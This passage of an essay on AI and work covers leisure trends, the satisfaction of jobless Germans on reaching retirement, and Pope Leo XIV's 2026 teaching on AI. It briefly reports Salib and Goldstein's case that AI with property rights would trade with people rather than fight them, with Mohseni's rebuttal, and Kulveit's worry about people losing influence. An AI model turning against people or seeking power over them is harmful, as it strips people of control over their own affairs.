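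People did gain free time in other ways. They now start work later in life and have longer retirements, and household appliances save hours of housework. Aguiar and Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), found that American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women gained four to eight.

Keynes also assumed that people would choose shorter hours because they had enough money. General AI could instead give them free time by taking their jobs, which is a very different experience. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. They were no longer failing to do what society expected of them. This suggests that people could be content without jobs if nobody expected them to work, but that expectation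 may change more slowly than AI does.

### Pope Leo XIV on AI

Religions have long offered people a sense of worth that doesn't depend on their jobs. When Pope Leo XIV took office in 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution with an 1891 letter on workers' rights. In May 2026 he published his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

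Leo warned AI scientists on October 30 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein support such rights, arguing that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, they would have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. Mohseni replies that this reason would disappear once people had nothing that AI needed.

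Leo also said that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. This oversight would preserve some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose, because a government would still need human consent to imprison or kill. He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.
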